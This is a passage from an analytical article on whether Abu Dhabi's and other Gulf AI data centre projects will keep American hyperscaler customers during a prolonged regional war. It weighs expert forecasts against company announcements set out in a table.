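Abu Dhabi can pay for the data halls and insure them itself, but it still needs customers to use them. Ma, who teaches at New York University, told Fattah and colleagues in September that hyperscalers would "most likely" hedge by spreading their data centres across more of the world. Ma warned that without long-term commitments from hyperscalers and clear American rules, the Gulf's largest projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers".

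Ma sounded more confident in the earlier Semafor column, which argued that Gulf governments would not abandon their plans and that the attacks had affected only three of the region's 233 data centres. That is compatible with Ma's later view, which concerns the governments' foreign customers. But the low count is not very reassuring, because two of the three sites belonged to the same AWS region and together took much of it down.

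Soliman has made the fullest case that the projects will survive, citing three advantages that the war has not removed: state capital that can wait for returns, cheap energy, and a location close to South Asia, East Africa and the Mediterranean. Soliman also points out that Gulf states supply much of the money for joint projects, so American partners risk less of their own.

Capital is the strongest argument. Construction has continued, and if G42 owns both the data halls and the chips, OpenAI would lose computing time in a direct hit but not billions of dollars of equipment. Energy is a weaker argument, because GovAI found that it is cheaper in the United States.

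Distance matters for some services. Soliman estimates that a message takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to travel from the Gulf to South Asia and back, compared with 150 to 200 from the American east coast. A user would notice the difference in a voice conversation, but hardly at all with a chatbot that takes several seconds to write an answer.

Soliman's historical comparisons are less convincing. Soliman cites Ukraine, which expanded its defence industry under bombardment, and Taiwan, which built the world's most important chip industry under threat from China. Both had to build at home, whereas Microsoft or Amazon can choose another country. Soliman partly concedes this, writing that American companies answer to shareholders and that some had adopted a wait-and-see attitude.

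Others went further, arguing that the war had helped. Nvidia's Domenech told Essaid that people now understood how important sovereign AI was. Combs reports in *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* that Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, thought the conflict had in some ways "fortified the case" for American partnerships in the Gulf. At the same event in June, Soliman said that any business in the Gulf had "priced that risk in". Insurers, at least, had not, since they had to raise their prices twentyfold.

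Domenech has a commercial interest in selling chips, but the remark may well be right about customers who have to keep their data in the country. At the same event, Aleria's Leandri estimated that about 30% of the company's work needed sovereign systems. The other 70% could run abroad, and this is the business hyperscalers could move. Local demand could therefore grow while foreign companies became more cautious.

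Many of the optimistic forecasts were also conditional. Analysts in a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent were cautiously optimistic if the conflict subsided within weeks. EnterpriseAM expected hyperscalers to look at other regions if the war lingered, and Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI, a British defence think tank, thought the reasons to build in the Gulf still held "for now". DW's *How the Iran war impacts Abu Dhabi's AI plans* (2026) quotes Sebastian Sons of the German think tank CARPO, who expected lasting damage only if the conflict dragged on and the UAE failed to adapt. By December the fighting had continued on and off for nine months, so these forecasts had become less encouraging.

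Companies' decisions are better evidence than any of these opinions, and most of those made public by December favoured staying.

| Company | What it did or announced during the war | How much it tells |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed new agreements in Abu Dhabi in November, after pulling back from other foreign Stargate sites | It kept the UAE while cutting elsewhere |
| Amazon | Promised up to 50 MW in Saudi Arabia by 2028 | New but small |
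| Microsoft | Confirmed that its Saudi data centres would open to customers in November | Completes an earlier plan |
| Nvidia and Humain | Planned about 27,000 GPUs and up to 84 MW in Saudi Arabia | A new order in the war's eighth month |
| Brookfield | Confirmed a $20 billion partnership in Qatar | Investment continues, outside the UAE |
| Pure Data Centre Group | Paused all Middle Eastern investments | A private developer whose own site was hit |

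No large American partner has announced that it is leaving the Abu Dhabi campus. Fattah and colleagues found that the main American partners had said little in public since the war began, and Microsoft declined to comment on its plans. None of the commitments in the table covers the other 4 GW of the campus. The Amazon and Humain plans are both in Saudi Arabia and total 134 MW, less than 3% of the campus's planned size.

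A company hedging its exposure to the Gulf would finish what it had started, sign few new contracts there and add capacity elsewhere without announcing it. Jacopo Pichelli of FTI Capital Advisors, who advises data centre operators in the region, told Fattah and colleagues that local investors were undeterred, while some international ones were waiting. Khazna said it had seen no slowdown in customer demand, but a company that needs customers for its data centres would be unlikely to report one.

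New announcements may also become a less reliable sign of commitment. After Huang's departure from Nvidia, Winter-Levy told Hancock that the company would probably make "fewer splashy announcements of new deals" in the Gulf. Soliman thought the relationship was solid but said losing Huang "takes something off the table".

Empty halls would be expensive, but they would cost G42 less than a full data centre. Builders usually receive the chips last, so if customers withdrew before then, G42 would have spent perhaps $2 billion of the first phase's $7.6 billion. It could still order chips later or rent the halls to someone else. The first phase is unlikely to stand empty because OpenAI is due to use it. The risk is greater for the later halls, and a signed lease from Microsoft, Amazon or another hyperscaler before construction starts would reduce it more than further assurances from Abu Dhabi.
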